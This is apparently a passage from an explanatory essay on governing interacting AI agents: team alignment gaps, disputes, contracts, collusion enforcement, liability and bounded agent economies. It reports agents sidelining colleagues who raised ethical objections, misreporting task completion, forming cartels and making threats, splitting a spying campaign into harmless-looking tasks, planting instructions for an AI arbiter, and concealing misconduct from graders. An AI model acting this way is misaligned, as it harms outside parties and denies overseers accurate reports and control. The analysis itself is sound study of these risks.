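*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same language model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy had to advise a client. These tasks drew on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a lender that made money through discriminatory loans. Two other tasks involved writing software.

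Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Single agents refused the task more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap. People who rated 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing whether each came from a team or a single agent gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

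Dividing the work seems to be one cause. An agent preparing a financial forecast sees only its own part of the job and may not consider whether the whole plan is legal. Also, when some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, the others stopped emailing them. In a software task, an agent proposed recommending as much misinformation as possible because misinformation attracted more views. A second agent approved this, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

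People can exploit this weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other instances of Claude.

The gap isn't inevitable. With Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's models showed little or no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but developers would have to test agents together to find out.

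### A dispute over 200 chairs

Agents from different companies don't share a manager, so they need another way to settle disputes. Suppose a shop's agent orders 200 black chairs from a factory's agent for $20,000. The factory's agent then receives a message changing the colour to green, and the factory delivers green chairs, which are worth $8,000 less to the shop. The shop's agent denies sending the message.

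**Identity and reputation.** Someone has to find out who sent the message. If each company registers a cryptographic key and its agent signs every message with it, the factory's agent should have been suspicious of an unsigned message. Signatures protect against impersonation, but the shop's agent may still have signed and sent the message by mistake.

A stable identity also lets agents build reputations, which discourage them from cheating a partner they won't meet again. Suppose the factory could gain $8,000 by cheating the shop, but would then lose $500 in profit on each of its next 20 orders as word spread. The $10,000 loss would outweigh the gain. If its agent could return under a new name for $100, cheating would be profitable again. The reputation therefore has to belong to the company, or newcomers have to pay a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

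**Separate permissions.** Even if the signature is genuine, the shop might have let its agent place orders but required a manager to approve changes. If the factory's agent could check this limit, it could reject the message. Permissions limit unauthorised actions and sabotage, and they would have prevented the worst of the fight over the Python backend. They don't prevent bad decisions that an agent is authorised to make.

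**Escrow and enforceable contracts** address the fear that the other side will break its promise. The shop can pay the $20,000 to a third party, which releases the money when the right chairs arrive. The factory then knows the money exists, and the shop knows the factory can't disappear with it.

The third party shouldn't rely on either agent's word. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported completing a task but the computer's state contradicted the report. A photograph taken by the delivery company would be better evidence. Software can check a chair's colour quite easily but would struggle to check whether it is comfortable, so only some terms of a contract can be enforced automatically.

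**A human or neutral arbiter** can decide cases that the contract may not cover, such as a change that an agent sent by mistake. For example, the arbiter could decide that the factory's agent should have questioned a change that arrived an hour before production. If the arbiter thinks both sides are equally at fault, it can release $16,000 to the factory and return $4,000 to the shop, so that each bears half the loss. The companies can choose the arbiter and the rules before anything goes wrong, whereas the three Claude agents settled their dispute with a tournament that their users had no say in.

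It is reasonable to pay a person $300 to judge this dispute, but not to judge each of thousands of $5 disputes. An AI arbiter could handle the small ones, with a right of appeal to a person. But either party might hide instructions to the arbiter in its evidence, and an arbiter running on the same model as one of the parties might make the same mistakes. Anderson recommends that AI monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, and this seems sensible for arbiters too. Extra scrutiny doesn't always work, though. Shen and colleagues found that simple forms of review didn't close the gap between teams and single agents.

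### Testing reputation, mediators and contracts

Some of these remedies have experimental support. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language-model agents play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, then changed the rules. In the table, 0% means the agents did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100% as well as if everyone had cooperated.

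| Rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, showing only a player's own past games | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

A mediator makes an agent's choice for it if the agent agrees. In the shared server example, where two agents can each wait or flood, a mediator could promise to choose waiting for both agents if both sign up, but flooding for an agent that signs up alone. If both sign up, each completes 6 jobs. An agent that stays out and floods completes only 2, because the mediator floods for the other. Signing up is never worse than staying out, so a selfish agent can safely do it.

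A contract can instead change the payoffs so that waiting is better whatever the other agent does. Suppose the agents agree that one that floods must give the other the equivalent of 4 jobs. Against an agent that waits, flooding is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, less than the 6 from waiting. Against an agent that floods, waiting is worth 1 + 4 = 5, while flooding back is worth only 2.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switched to the most successful models. The agents' share of the possible gain fell to 2% with no special rule, but rose to at least 99% with repeated games, mediators or contracts. Competitive selection can therefore spread cooperation as well as selfish behaviour, if the rules make cooperation profitable.

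Reputation worked surprisingly badly, although in theory it can also sustain full cooperation. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, so they had little reason to maintain a good reputation. Adding the records of past partners reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models struggled to use so much information.

The figures probably overstate how well mediators and contracts would work in real trade, because the games were simple and the experiment enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost. Some models also handled contracts poorly. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, got only 45% of the possible gain with them.

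### Competition rules

Cooperation between agents can often harm outsiders, though it could not in these games. Suppose the factory's agent offers to cover the shop's whole $8,000 loss if the shop never sells the factory's chairs for less than $150, and offers every other shop in town the same terms. The shops and the factory may all gain, so none of them will complain, and the customers will pay more. Escrow and arbitration could even help enforce the deal.

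Competition rules against this kind of collusion need an enforcer that can act without waiting for one of the parties to complain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested such an enforcer on pairs of agents that ran competing firms. Each firm decided how much of each of two products to make, and the firms could collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival.

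Without any rules, collusion was severe in 50% of 90 runs. In another 90 runs, the agents' instructions included a written ban on collusion, but this didn't reliably help. In a final 90, software searched the public market data for signs that the firms had divided the market. It could warn a firm, then fine it, then suspend it, and a firm that stopped colluding could return to good standing. Collusion was severe in five of these runs (5.6%).

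The penalties work if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in each round, p is the chance that the enforcer acts on the evidence, and S is the expected cost of the penalty. If collusion brings in an extra $30 and the enforcer has a one-in-four chance of acting, the penalty has to be at least $120. Raising that chance to one in two would let it halve the penalty.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their own system, and they measured collusion by the same kind of pattern that triggered the penalties. The firms may have learned to avoid that pattern without competing much harder. Lower prices for customers would be stronger evidence that the system works.

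Instructions can sometimes help, even though the written ban failed. Telling models not to coerce other AI systems reduced the worst behaviour in the Manager Coercion Benchmark. But a company that profits from its agent's collusion has little reason to tell it not to collude.

### Liability of principals

Liability rules address cases where a company keeps the profits from its agents' behaviour and leaves the losses to others. Suppose the shop could spend $1,000 on an approval system that cut the chance of an $8,000 mistake from 20% to 5%, preventing an expected loss of $1,200. The shop has a financial reason to buy the system only if it, rather than the factory, has to pay for its agent's mistakes.

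Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, finds the basic principle in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which holds that a representative who makes an agreement with proper authority binds the person he represents. On this view, an agreement that a shop's AI agent makes within its authority binds the shop, even if no person there read the agents' messages.

The principle is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. The shop may blame the developer if the agent ignored a clear limit, and the developer may blame the shop for giving the agent too much access. Shapira and colleagues regard accountability for the harm agents cause as unresolved. Liability also does little to deter a company that has no money to lose, unless it has to buy insurance or leave a deposit.

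Sometimes no particular agent is responsible for an outcome. If thousands of pricing agents respond to one another and prices rise, nobody has authorised the general rise, even if an owner authorised each sale. Baronchelli points out that authorising an agent to make bargains doesn't settle who can challenge the terms that emerge from all the bargains together.

People may also not notice that they have lost anything. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees. In some runs, it randomly assigned each employee an agent running on either Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Employees with weaker agents got worse deals on average, but rated them almost as fair as the other employees rated theirs. The result shows that a principal who sees only its own agent's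 deals can learn little from them, though a worse deal isn't necessarily a wrong that a court should correct.

### Agent economies with a boundary

Another approach is to limit how far the damage can spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a "sandbox economy", a set of connected markets where agents trade with one another. The paper calls this economy permeable if it and the human economy can easily affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident unless people design something else. They worry that a sudden failure there could spread to the human economy, much as automated trading apparently contributed to the American stock market's "flash crash" in 2010.

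One proposal is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose a fault makes some agents pay 1,000 times the normal price for computing time. If the sellers can exchange what they earn for dollars at once, the companies running those agents may lose a lot of money before anyone notices. If each seller can exchange only $10,000 a day and a person has to approve anything larger, the companies have time to stop the damage.

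The currency could also help agents compromise. If two people's agents want to book the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for credits, then spend them on something its user wants more.

A completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy real goods and services for people. Any useful boundary will therefore let some harm through. It also needs wide support, since no single company controls how permeable the whole economy is. If one company gains customers by letting its agents trade freely outside the boundary, others will be tempted to follow. A boundary also does not protect a company from fraud or sabotage against its agent inside it.

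Bariach and Law are concerned with what happens inside such an environment. People have laws, reputations and shared norms that give them reasons for restraint, even if these don't always work. Agents have few of these. Bariach and Law therefore want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning individual models. In *CoopEval*, the same models cooperated far more once the rules changed, which supports this view.

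Someone still has to make and enforce the rules. Baronchelli thinks the likely result is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Suppose the shop's agent works on one platform and the factory's on another. The first platform might order an $8,000 refund while the second orders full payment. Even if both platforms had excellent rules, nobody could decide which order the companies should follow.

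The platforms could agree in advance on an outside arbiter, as companies in different countries often do. They could also accept a single authority over all of them, but if it could enforce its decisions on every agent, it would have some of the power of a singleton. Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among several institutions. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm, which is a good practical test of any arrangement.

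### Training agents to cooperate or to resist

Developers also have to decide how cooperative the agents themselves should be. An agent that readily helps other agents is easier to recruit for collusion. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its agents to work under a coordinator was an important reason they deferred to others during the Hugging Face attack.

Training agents to defend their own interests has caused different problems. Anthropic attributed its earlier models' cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena to training that was partly meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anderson suggests that resistance to exploitation could also tie agents more closely to their current goals and make them less corrigible.

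Rewarding agents for their individual contributions to a team may lead them to hide useful work from one another or claim credit they haven't earned. Adding an AI grader to penalise this may not solve the problem, because if the behaviour still brings high rewards when the grader misses it, the agents may learn during training to conceal it better.

Good institutions could ease this trade-off. The agents in *CoopEval* had selfish instructions but still cooperated when they could make enforceable contracts, so developers may not need to train agents to be generous to everyone. But institutions won't cover every situation, and agents will still need to recognise when cooperation harms somebody else.

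Researchers could test this with the dispute over the chairs. They could offer the shop's agent the fair settlement, in which each side bears half the loss, and, separately, the deal that fixes a minimum price. Suppose a new training method raises the agent's acceptance of the fair settlement from 60% to 90%, but also raises its acceptance of the price-fixing deal from 20% to 50%. The method has mostly made the agent more agreeable. A better method would raise acceptance of the fair settlement without raising acceptance of the price-fixing deal.
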